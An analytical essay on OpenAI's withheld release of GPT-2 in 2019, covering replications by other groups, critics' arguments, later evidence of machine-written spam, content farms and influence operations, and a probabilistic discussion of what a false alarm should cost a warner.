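|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | University of Washington and Allen Institute (Grover) | About as many as the largest GPT-2 | Training code and smaller versions at once, the largest version in September |
| June | Connor Leahy | 1.5 billion | Blog posts, but not the full model |
| June | Facebook and Harvard | 1.4 billion | A paper on detecting machine-written text, without the model |
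| August | NVIDIA (Megatron) | 8.3 billion | Training code, without the weights |
| 22 August | Gokaslan and Cohen (OpenGPT-2) | 1.5 billion | The full weights |
| September | Salesforce (CTRL) | 1.6 billion | The full weights |

According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew by August of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, some of which were staging their own releases. Lipton had been roughly right about how many laboratories could replicate it, but somewhat optimistic about how quickly they would.

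Chip makers helped researchers build these models. Grover, Leahy's model, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL all ran on Google's cloud service. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted researchers to publish work that, for a while, was much easier to do on its chips than on anyone else's. Google did not want the attention that Leahy had attracted, and its staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. NVIDIA, the rival chip maker, then published code for training such models on its own hardware but kept the weights private, which a senior OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. Gokaslan said a high-school student with that code and enough money could have trained such a model.

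### How much time the withholding bought

From 22 August, 189 days after the announcement, anyone could download a slightly weaker equivalent of the largest GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the original for another 75 days. Shevlane estimates the delay for a malicious user at 4 to 7 months. The lower figure presumably allows for Grover, whose lead author, Rowan Zellers, sent the largest version to researchers who emailed him from late May. He looked up their names on Google first, but a determined impostor might have obtained it.

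The delay affected some actors more than others. Publication makes the most difference to people who can use research but could not have produced it themselves. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) calls this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". State agencies and large companies were above it. On Howard's figures, they could train their own GPT-2 in about a month for $100,000 or less, so even allowing time for preparation, the withholding probably delayed them by two or three months at most. Zelikman admitted that these were among the actors with the most to gain from the model. People who could not run the code were below the zone, and published weights would have been useless to them until someone built an easy tool around the weights.

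People such as spammers and small propaganda outfits, with a programmer but no budget for training, fell in between. They waited the full six months for text of the largest model's quality, but it was only a small improvement on what was already available. They had been able to use the 355-million-parameter version since May, and two days before the Brown students published, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, whose text Cornell's readers found almost as credible as the largest model's.

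A reader had pointed out in the comments on Lipton's post that OpenAI claimed only to be buying time. Lipton replied that withholding this model achieved nothing, but it did delay the people in the middle group by about six months. The value of that delay depends on how people used it. Zelikman hoped that lawmakers would use it, and doubted that a promise to publish after a fixed number of months would put enough pressure on them.

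Shevlane and Dafoe object to the futility argument's reasoning as well as its forecast. A researcher who publishes because someone else soon will is relying on a second researcher, who could use the same excuse by pointing to a third. They propose that each researcher set this consideration aside and ask what decision the whole field should adopt. This is sensible advice about norms, but it is less useful to a laboratory that wants to know what its own decision will accomplish, since the rest of the field may not follow it.

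Some of the field went along with OpenAI in 2019, including Hugging Face and AI21 Labs, although AI21 thought that people were overemphasising the fake-news risk. Shevlane argues that companies found this easier than universities because they can review papers before publication and block them, and because they employ lawyers and press officers who worry about such things. He calls the staged release a partial success.

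The public warning also undermined the withholding. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), in *Pretrained AI Models*, argue that knowing something can be done often motivates people more than a detailed description of how to do it. Leahy, for example, told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, and that it was "much cooler to do something scary". A laboratory that announces a dangerous model and explains in a paper how it made it will attract curious people, though it will also slow down cautious ones.

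No OpenAI policy could have kept models like GPT-2 out of reach for long, because training costs were falling. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) puts the price of training a GPT-2-class model from scratch at around $20.

### What other researchers lost

Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, was the angriest of the prominent critics. She called the decision "Malicious BS" in a tweet, The Lowdown Blog reported. She argued that universities can't afford the computing power and data needed for research at this scale, so academics depend on rich laboratories to share what they build and are at a serious disadvantage when a laboratory stops sharing. She accused OpenAI of using its influence to make the field more closed.

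Zhang also wrote that nobody doubted OpenAI's results, but that this trust rested on its earlier open work. Other laboratories might exaggerate, and outsiders couldn't catch them without examining their models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, worried more that if a respected laboratory could withhold a model on its own authority, others might start to think this acceptable. Companies already have reasons to keep data and code to themselves, EFF argued, and the expectation of openness is one of the few pressures on them to share. Google had fully released BERT less than six months earlier, and a wave of other research had followed from it.

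EFF proposed giving academics the full model. Zelikman, on the opposite side, suggested something similar, with non-profit institutions getting access under contract for defined research. OpenAI moved in that direction when it took on its four research partners. In Lawfare, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof credited OpenAI for this, because sharing with trusted participants reduces the advantage that closed publication gives to large institutions.

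Only four groups had early access, however, and most AI researchers had to wait for each public release like everyone else. Zellers thought this was the worst part of OpenAI's policy, because researchers could not prepare defences against a model they could not study. His own arrangement, which used Google searches to check researchers, shows why OpenAI hesitated. In 2019 nobody had a system that could admit researchers quickly and also check them properly.

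The objection about checking is weaker than the one about money. The replications that embarrassed OpenAI also showed that the approach worked as its paper described. But only people with tens of thousands of dollars, or a sponsor like Google, could check the results this way. Howard thought the most serious threat was a foreign power with $100,000 to spend on swaying an election. He saw that withholding the weights would not stop such a power but would stop others, including small organisations with no bad intentions.

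That harm was real but temporary, lasting less than nine months for the largest version and a shorter time for the others. The EFF's fear about precedent concerned a longer period, and OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 in 2020 partly supports it.

### Whether publishing protects people

Several critics agreed that GPT-2 could do harm and thought this was a reason to publish it. They argued that attackers would get such a model anyway, while defenders needed it to build detectors and understand the threat, so publication would help defenders more. Zellers held this view and thought Grover's own detectors were a good enough defence for the time being. Howard, setting out the case for release, wrote that the only practical defence he could see was to use the same tools to identify disinformation and push back against it, and that many people working together would do this better than a few. He did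 not reach a conclusion himself, and he disliked the idea of publishing without warning, which he compared to a zero-day attack, one that exploits a software flaw before anyone has had a chance to prepare.

Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, argued for openness from two opposite premises. He first criticised OpenAI on the grounds that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released CTRL in September, he wrote that they were dangerous, and that this made it more important for researchers to have them. He may have changed his mind about the risk, but reaching the same conclusion both times suggests that his preference for openness came before his argument about security.

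Zhang offered the most developed version. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. He argued that public awareness takes away most of a deceptive technology's power but does not protect anyone from a bomb. Stalin could have his enemies erased from photographs because few people realised this was possible. Photoshop later gave high-school students the same ability, but society was relatively unharmed because everyone had heard of it. Zhang expected people to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way. He accepted a short delay but urged OpenAI to commit to a release date.

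Zelikman doubted the comparison. He argued that a photograph usually supports a claim somebody has made in words, and that if people stop trusting the words they have little else to rely on. He considered how an online forum might adapt. It could verify every user's identity, which would end anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trusted, which would formalise echo chambers. Or everyone could write at greater length, which few would want to do and which better models would soon match. His main worry was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Fake comments to the American telecommunications regulator against net neutrality had been detectable because they followed almost identical templates, and GPT-2 could make each one different.

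Zhang's argument has another gap. Scepticism requires people to know that machines can write convincing text, and OpenAI told them this in its public warning, without releasing the weights. Zhang answered that few people read a research blog, while an open model leads to websites and artworks that reach a much wider audience. That is plausible, but February's headlines had also reached a fairly wide audience.

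Shevlane and Dafoe found that the idea that openness protects people came from computer security, and that both sides had borrowed it. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw privately before telling the public. Gokaslan used the same comparison against OpenAI, because the delay before a software flaw is made public is often only about a month.

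Disclosure works well for software because the maker can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users' machines. Someone else would probably have found the flaw anyway. AI systems that imitate people, however, tend to exploit ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and cannot be changed overnight. Readers' assumption that a person wrote the comment in front of them is a similar habit. Teaching people to drop it is slow and may leave them distrusting true information as well.

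Their framework compares how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. For each side, this depends on whether people would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, it also depends on whether a remedy exists and how easily it spreads. For fake text, the main defenders are companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could probably work out a new technique themselves, so publication helps them less than one might suppose. Detectors are a limited remedy. Grover's developers found that fake articles were harder to catch if an attacker had first run them through the detector and kept only those that passed, unless the detector could train on many such articles.

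Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny, so their conclusion does not settle whether OpenAI should have released GPT-2, but it does remove the presumption that openness is always safer.

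EFF had noticed the same flaw in the comparison a year earlier and drawn nearly the opposite lesson. With fake news there is no software maker to alert, because the vulnerability is in society, so no fixed period of secrecy would make the eventual release safer. The two positions can be reconciled. If nobody can write a patch, neither publishing nor waiting will produce one. A delay helps only if people use it, for example to build detectors or warn the platforms.

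### The charge of publicity-seeking

The most widespread accusation was that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for the headlines. Critics inferred this motive because OpenAI benefited from attention, stories about dangerous AI attract it, and OpenAI had shown the model to reporters before researchers could see it. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* reported that researchers were calling the decision a media stunt. It also noted that no major research group was previously known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons.

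Matt Gardner, a language researcher, tweeted that no researchers he knew of had seen the large model, although journalists had, and concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". EFF also reported that a small number of journalists had been given access to the full model, and complained that OpenAI had published only a short list of general risks, with nothing resembling a rigorous assessment. Lipton accused OpenAI of habitually using its blog to win attention for immature work. But he thought both sides might be partly right, and found it plausible that OpenAI's staff had been genuinely concerned when they saw the fake articles.

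Lowe took the charge seriously, though he had friends at OpenAI. He pointed out that a non-profit gains more than most from publicity, which probably brings in donations. He wrote that outsiders could not know whether OpenAI was mainly after influence and money. He believed it was sincere because he knew many of the people there, a reason his readers did not share. His better argument was that even if greed had driven the decision, researchers would still need to work out what to do with research that people could misuse.

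OpenAI's Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage defended the decision in a panel discussion covered in VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society*. They said they were being cautious because they were not highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad. Anandkumar, on the same panel, called the approach counterproductive. The senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron later said that the staff had not been naive about the reception and had expected the decision to be awful for everyone. This is weak evidence against the idea that they simply wanted coverage, since Cameron had a strong incentive to say it.

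In Shevlane's explanation, a laboratory that withholds a model has to argue that the model can do something new, since there is no point in withholding what everybody already has. This sounds like boasting in a field that gives credit for novelty, and university researchers already felt that companies took more than their share of it. An honest warning about a new capability would therefore have drawn much the same accusation as a cynical one, so we can infer little from the accusation alone about whether OpenAI's warning was honest.

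This does not explain why OpenAI went to reporters first. It could have invited a few outside researchers to test the model in January, under the same sort of agreement it later used with Cornell and Middlebury. Those researchers could then have told reporters how good and how new the text was, and the charge would have been much weaker. OpenAI's own staff acknowledged that it wanted attention for the debate about publishing, but it went to the press before it had organized that debate.

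The coverage was also bad for security, if OpenAI was right that February's press stories had prompted the talk of misuse that its staff found online.

Lowe was disappointed by the sarcasm of famous researchers because students copy them, and he remembered being easily influenced in that way himself. After he changed his mind, Leahy described the field's rule as "publish everything or we will make fun of you" and admitted that he had been part of the problem.

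## Did the feared harms fail to appear?

People who say nothing happened after OpenAI held back GPT-2 may mean that nobody saw misuse during the nine months it was withheld, that GPT-2 itself never did serious harm, or that text generators in general did not bring the harms OpenAI listed. OpenAI saw almost no misuse in 2019, and GPT-2 probably never did much damage. But people now use text generators for all four of the misuses OpenAI named, and machine-written text has become far more common. How much harm this misuse does is much harder to establish than how often it happens.

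### The nine months

OpenAI monitored for misuse in 2019 and found people discussing it but no working examples. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that people with low or moderate skills were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought in February. GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to write convincing messages consistently. The researchers expected that this difficulty would lead somebody to build a public service for producing text in bulk, which unskilled people could misuse as they had misused an easy face-swapping app. They called this a substantial threat but could not predict when it would arrive.

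The monitoring covered public forums, so a competent person working alone could easily avoid it. In the last week of October 2019, days before OpenAI published the full model, a student was using GPT-2 to write more than half of the public comments on an American health policy.

### A thousand comments about Idaho

A US state must apply for a waiver to depart from the federal rules of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the federal agency in charge invites the public to comment. According to Harvard (2020), Max Weiss, a 21-year-old undergraduate there, had learned how much advocacy groups value these consultations and realised how easily a program could flood one. He chose to test this on the consultation for Idaho's waiver, which would make some patients report on their work.

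For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss downloaded 18,896 comments from 21 earlier consultations in 17 states, changed the place names to Idaho ones and fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the result. The model generated 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant. Some were arguments about costs and paperwork, and others were invented personal stories.

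From 26 to 30 October, another program submitted the comments through the agency's website at irregular intervals. After 897 comments, the site began blocking Weiss's internet address, so the program sent the remaining 104 through computers in Seattle and Frankfurt. His comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 the agency received.

Weiss then recruited people on Mechanical Turk to tell the fake comments from the human ones. The 108 who passed a preliminary test each judged 20 comments, drawn from 50 fake and 50 presumably real ones, and were right 49.63% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They attributed 31% of the fake comments and 33% of the human ones to a machine.

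On 4 November, the first working day after the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency what he had done and formally withdrew all his comments. He had ended each one with a short tag so that officials could find it.

Weiss had made the task fairly easy for GPT-2. He discarded about half of the comments he read, and the rest were short pieces on one subject, in a genre where many real contributors copy from templates. But somebody who wanted to swamp a consultation would take the same shortcuts, and Weiss put the cost at under $100, excluding the survey. He also thought the agency would not have identified the comments if he had kept quiet. OpenAI's failure to see misuse is therefore weaker evidence that none took place.

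Weiss ran his experiment with the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had published on the first day, so withholding the larger versions did nothing to stop him.

### Whether anyone did worse with GPT-2

In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019), 80 participants did little better than guessing when they tried to identify fake reviews generated by GPT-2.

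GPT-2 could deceive people, but nobody seems to have documented a spammer, fraudster or propagandist doing serious damage with it, perhaps partly because its text is hard to trace. *Tortured phrases* (2021), an investigation of suspect scientific papers, tried a detector built for GPT-2's output and found that it also flagged automatic translations, so a positive result could not show that GPT-2 had written a text.

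Still, a large wave of misuse would probably have left some trace. One good reason no such wave came is that simpler methods already worked. Weiss cites an analysis that attributed 96% of the 22 million comments in the 2017 net-neutrality consultation to programs that swapped words in and out of fixed sentences. Analysts spotted these comments only after they were submitted.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later gave another explanation in *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2024). He recalled that he and his colleagues had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the technology. By 2024 he thought few organisations had OpenAI's skills, even among intelligence agencies. In his view, the disruptive uses grew only when companies offered very simple interfaces such as ChatGPT.

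### Machine-written news and web pages

The first misuse on OpenAI's list was writing misleading news articles. Machine-written text in general has spread. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages that a crawler could reach in August 2026 had AI-generated text (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The estimated share was low before commercial language models arrived in late 2022 and early 2023. The figure includes pages that a model only edited, so many of them may not be misleading.

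*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) looked for whole websites that consisted mostly of machine-written prose. Such sites made up 2.0% of those first archived in late 2022 and 20.9% of those first archived in early 2026. These figures are lower bounds, because the free detector used in the study misses much of what the newest models write. It recognised none of the 67 sites the researchers made in September 2026 with Wix, a commercial website builder. The sites also reach ordinary readers. When the researchers put 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025, 63.5% returned at least one such site in the top 20 results.

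Most owners of the machine-written sites seem to want money. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive behind 79.6% of these sites, compared with 59.9% of the others. Eighteen sites sharing one advertising account had published over 290,000 posts. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, under the name of a single invented author. In 2024, Clark thought such low-grade content was probably the most disruptive use of language models so far, and he admitted that OpenAI had not listed it.

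Established newspapers may have changed much less. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), a study of three Turkish news outlets, estimated that ChatGPT had rewritten or revised about 2.5% of their articles over four years. Three outlets in one country are a small sample, and a classifier can miss many AI-revised articles. None of these studies counts false stories or the people who believed them, which is what OpenAI warned about.

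### Phishing, spam and fraud

Most of the evidence on fraud consists of individual cases. He and Govindan cite research that found machine-written text increasing in malicious email, and OpenAI regularly finds criminals among its users. In its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI said it had banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had asked ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware. CyberScoop reported that scammers and other abusers mostly ask for routine help, such as basic research or translating phishing emails.

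OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency to entrap young men in Indonesia. Its operators wrote some of their material by prompting ChatGPT by hand and also used an automated chatbot. This combination of impersonation and automated fraud is close to what OpenAI feared in 2019.

Cases like these show that fraudsters use text generators, but not that victims lose more money as a result. A scammer who translates an email with ChatGPT might otherwise have used ordinary translation software. Machine-written spam may also replace spam that people used to write by hand, so its share can rise without increasing the total damage. To measure the harm, someone would have to compare losses, or at least success rates, with and without the models. A company that sees only what people type into its own chatbot would struggle to make that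 comparison.

### Fake people and state campaigns

Influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, often combine the other two items on OpenAI's list, impersonation and faked social-media posts. OpenAI rates these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond where it began. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), none of the five operations OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above 2.

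Fake accounts have mostly continued to fail since then. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese-immigrant characters and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several platforms. One campaign spread the false claim that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI put the campaign in the lowest category because it stayed on one platform and most of its posts drew little or no response.

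OpenAI reported two more successful operations on 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) gives their ratings, and the table lists them beside earlier ones.

| Reported by OpenAI | Operation | Rating (1 to 6) | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from China, Iran, Israel and Russia | None above 2 | Little impact |
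| October 2024 | Russian operation behind the "Newstop Africa" accounts | 3 | Apparent partnerships with other outlets, but only 172 followers on X by August 2025 |
| October 2026 | Iranian operation with seven fake journalists | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| October 2026 | Russian operation with a fake research centre in Latin America | 5 | Fact-checks, official denials and a response from a European politician |

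The Iranian operation comes closest to what OpenAI warned about in 2019. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to pitch them to editors under invented names. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social-media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026) that a few years earlier such an operation would have struggled much more to write articles that legitimate outlets would accept.

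The Russian operation reached further, but text generation contributed less to it. Its operators ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center. The center's Latin American staff wrote most of its material and apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also circulated fake audio recordings. In one, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

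Their widest success began in Peru, where, by their own account, they posed as a regional education authority and persuaded some schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. After a Polish news report, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering Poland.

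NPR reports that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, sometimes taking credit for events they had not caused. AI-made fakes were a minority of their work. OpenAI thought that both operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before the AI age, though AI made some of the work easier. The high rating is therefore poor evidence that machine-written text made the Russian campaign succeed.

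OpenAI's sample is also incomplete. OpenAI can report only the operations that used its models and that it caught, and it may never learn of a group that runs a downloaded model on the group's own computers. The number of campaigns could be much larger than reported, and those that escaped detection may have been better run.

Even perfect figures on reach would not show whether anyone changed their mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. The Cornell researchers had found that many readers believed GPT-2's stories without changing their views on foreign policy.

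### Whether the precaution prevented the harm

A defender of OpenAI might reply that little harm appeared in 2019 because withholding worked. Successful precautions do tend to look unnecessary afterwards, because nobody sees the harm they prevented. The standard example is the year 2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year and could not tell 2000 from 1900. Companies and governments spent years and vast sums correcting them, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated. Programmers answered that their fixes had prevented the trouble. Sceptics pointed to countries that had done much less and had also avoided serious problems.

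That dispute is hard to settle because both sides were arguing about what would have happened without the repairs. The comparison is much easier for GPT-2 because OpenAI ended the precaution itself. It published the full model on 5 November 2019, and the Brown students' near-equivalent had been available since August. Anyone could then use GPT-2 for about three years before ChatGPT appeared, and no wave of misuse followed. He and Govindan's figure of 2.0% for websites first archived in late 2022 suggests that little machine-written prose had reached the web by then. Even that figure may be too high, since some of those sites may have switched to machine-written prose later.

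The delay could still have helped if people had used it to prepare. But in November OpenAI did not consider its detector accurate enough to rely on by itself, and it expected detection to become harder as models grew. If good defences had prevented widespread misuse, there should be records of platforms catching GPT-2 campaigns, but no such case is well known.

Clark suspects, though nobody can test it now, that fewer groups would have built their own GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

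### Being early and being wrong

The other common defence is that OpenAI was right because the harms did come. Clark was more careful in 2024, writing that "What we saw as imminent and significant turned out to be further away". He said everything on the list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and that so far it had mattered less than he had expected.

A warning of this kind makes several forecasts: the sort of harm, who will do it, the system they will use, the date and the severity. A warning was early if it got only the date wrong, and it was wrong if the harm never came or came for unrelated reasons. By this standard OpenAI was early about the Iranian journalists, since propagandists did use a language model to produce plausible articles under false names. It did not foresee the commercial content farms that now account for much of the machine-written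 web. The evidence is too thin to say much about severity, beyond Clark's impression that the internet "still has integrity".

An early warning can still be useful because it gives people time to prepare, but an early restriction is harder to defend by its results. Keeping GPT-2's weights private until November 2019 could prevent only misuse of GPT-2 during those months and later misuse that others used the extra time to prepare for. It could not delay harms that people would cause with ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI also could not have kept the restriction going until those harms arrived, because training such a model was getting cheaper so quickly.

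A warning without a date also risks being impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say it was early. OpenAI's February list had no dates, but by November its staff had added conditions that anyone could check later. They expected misuse to increase once the text became more reliable, and they expected an easy public service to put misuse within reach of unskilled people. Both changes came with ChatGPT and its competitors, and machine-written websites then became more common, although the changes came so close together that it is hard to tell which mattered more. That forecast has held up well, but it supports withholding GPT-2 only if GPT-2 already met the conditions, and OpenAI's own monitoring in 2019 suggested that it did not.

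## What "crying wolf" means and what one false alarm should cost

Critics of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 often say that the company cried wolf. In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy repeatedly tricks his neighbours by shouting that a wolf is attacking the sheep. When a real wolf comes, they think he is tricking them again and stay at home, and the wolf eats the flock. The Greek version ends with a moral about liars. People now use the phrase more loosely, for anyone who raised an alarm about something that turned out fine. The looser use still carries much of the original shame, so it matters what the accused person did.

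### A lie, a mistake, a warning or a precaution

Suppose the villagers search the hillside and find no wolf. The boy might have done any of these things:

- He lied. He shouted "wolf" without believing there was one.
- He made a confident prediction that failed. He was sure he saw a wolf, and it was a dog.
- He gave a low-probability warning. He said there was probably no wolf, but that somebody ought to look.
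- He took a precaution without predicting anything. He brought the sheep in at dusk because he couldn't see the far side of the field.

When the villagers find no wolf, they should draw a different conclusion in each case. The wolf's absence has no bearing on whether the boy lied, since a liar can be right by luck. It is strong evidence against a confident prediction but only weak evidence against a low-probability warning, since most such warnings should be followed by no wolf. The precaution may have wasted an evening's grazing, but it involved no forecast that could turn out wrong.

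There is no good evidence that OpenAI lied about its fears, and even Lipton thought they might be genuine. Critics could still accuse it of deception. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020), the economist Joel Sobel argues that whether a statement is a lie depends on the accepted meaning of the words, while deception depends on how the audience interprets them, so a speaker can deceive people without lying. OpenAI could guess that journalists would exaggerate, but that doesn't mean it wanted readers to believe the exaggeration, which its own post contradicted.

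OpenAI did not confidently predict a disaster. Its staff wrote in the announcement that they "can also imagine" malicious uses, but gave no probability or date. They did make one firm prediction, that the public "will need to become more skeptical of text they find online", and it has held up well.

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a precaution, and in its public warning it did not say how likely the harm was. Headline writers turned the precaution and the warning into a confident prediction, and only that prediction failed.

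OpenAI's wish to practise for more dangerous models fits none of the four cases neatly. In an online discussion, *Should we cry "wolf"?*, participants consider what shepherds should do about a chihuahua-sized wolf. Shouting would give the villagers practice in responding, but they would picture a large wolf, find a tiny one and stop listening. If the shepherds keep quiet, everyone may get used to ignoring wolves, and then ignore slightly bigger ones. One participant suggests that the shepherds instead call truthfully for preparations against a real wolf.

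OpenAI's passages on publication norms came close to doing that, but they appeared in the same post as the unicorn story and the list of possible crimes. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drew a similar distinction when he told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned the fanfare.

### What one quiet outcome should do to trust

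Suppose a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist. When a reliable warner gives a probability, harm follows that often. When an alarmist warns, harm follows one time in a thousand, whatever number the alarmist gives. If the stated probability is p, harm fails to appear with probability 1 − p after a reliable warning and 0.999 after an alarmist's. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives the listener's trust (the probability that the warner is reliable) after n warnings that came to nothing:

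trust = (1 − p)ⁿ / ((1 − p)ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ)

For a single warning of 5%, this is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.999), so trust falls from 50% to about 49%.

| Probability the warner stated | Trust after one uneventful warning | Trust after ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | just under 50% | 48% |
| 5% | 49% | 38% |
| 20% | 44% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9% | practically 0 |

About 46 uneventful warnings of a 5% risk would damage trust as much as one failed warning of a 90% risk. Trust can also recover fast. Harm follows a 5% warning fifty times as often when the warner is reliable as when the warner is an alarmist, so if ten such warnings passed without harm and the eleventh came true, trust would rise from 38% to 97%. If the eleventh warning was about a disaster, that recovery would come too late to help prevent it.

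The figures depend on some assumptions, including the even starting odds, which were chosen for convenience. The example also assumes that everyone can tell whether the harm happened, but with GPT-2 nobody could be sure whether it had.

It also assumes that the warnings are independent. If all ten rest on a single theory with a 5% chance of being right, a reliable warner will be wrong on all ten 95% of the time. Ten false alarms should then lower trust only to 49%, the same as one would.

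Finally, it assumes that nobody prevented the harm. If a precaution would have prevented it, the absence of harm is no evidence about the warner's reliability, but OpenAI can't use that excuse for the years after it released the full model.

If a warner doesn't say how likely the harm is, the listener has to guess. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that OpenAI was unsure how best to characterise the risks, which is an honest reason for not giving a number, but the omission can still reduce trust. Suppose the listener thinks a reliable warner in OpenAI's position was equally likely to have meant 5% or 90%. The chance of a quiet outcome, if the warner is reliable, is then halfway between 95% and 10%, or 52.5%, and a quiet outcome lowers trust from 50% to 34%. A warner who had 5% in mind loses sixteen percentage points this way, but would have lost only one by stating the figure. A warner who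 had 90% in mind loses less trust by leaving the figure out. OpenAI's hedged wording suggests that its own figure was well below 90%, in which case it probably lost more trust by being vague than it would have by offering a rough number.

### How many false alarms are worth one success

Some people who worry about AI object that the charge of crying wolf leaves out what the villagers stand to lose. If an attack does a hundred times as much harm as turning out for nothing, the villagers are better off responding even with up to ninety-nine false alarms for every attack they stop. Serious warnings are worth giving while the danger is still unlikely, so most of the dangers should never happen, even when the warner is right about the odds. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues more generally that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone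 can safely ignore it. He complains that well-qualified commentators on AI risk overlook this.

People who make the ninety-nine-alarms argument also recognize its problem. Someone who warns of a disaster without ever saying it is likely can excuse every time it doesn't happen and keep raising alarms forever.

The updating example gives one way to set a limit on false alarms. If missing a wolf is a hundred times as bad as turning out for nothing, the village should turn out whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. When the village half trusts the boy, his first 5% warning means a chance of about 2.6% (half of 5% plus half of 0.1%). After ten such warnings with no wolf, the chance is 1.9%. After thirty, it drops just below 1%, and the village should stop turning out.

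Thirty is far fewer than ninety-nine because the larger figure applies to a village that already knows how often its warner is right. A real village has to learn that from the warnings. The limit can also be unfair to honest people. A perfectly reliable boy who puts the chance of a wolf at 5% every night has about a one-in-five chance of going thirty nights without a wolf and losing his audience through bad luck.

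The boy and his neighbours may also face different stakes. He could lose his flock, while they mainly lose sleep and a morning's work. For them the ratio might be ten to one, so they could reasonably ignore a warning that he was right to give. OpenAI chose the precaution with GPT-2, but much of the burden fell on researchers who could not afford to train such a model themselves.

Some of these writers prefer to address the problem by keeping score. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, so a 5% warning that comes to nothing scores 0.0025 and a 90% warning scores 0.81. Someone who repeatedly says 5% about things that never happen will slowly fall behind someone who says 0.1%. This would deal with the perpetual alarmist, but it requires probabilities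 and dates, which OpenAI's list of misuses didn't include.

Rare disasters also provide few chances to judge a warner, so listeners would do better to look at the warner's more ordinary forecasts, which can be checked more often. For example, OpenAI was right that others could reproduce GPT-2 and that machine-written text would become harder to detect. These forecasts were easier than predicting a crime wave, and other people made them too, but they are better evidence about OpenAI's judgment than a single year without a disaster.

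Warnings about successive versions of the same technology are harder to judge, because the technology may become dangerous at some unknown point. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) describes a doctor whose patient wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor objects that nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it anyway and is fine. The same thing happens with each higher dose. By the fifth, the doctor looks foolish, despite having said only that each dose might be dangerous.

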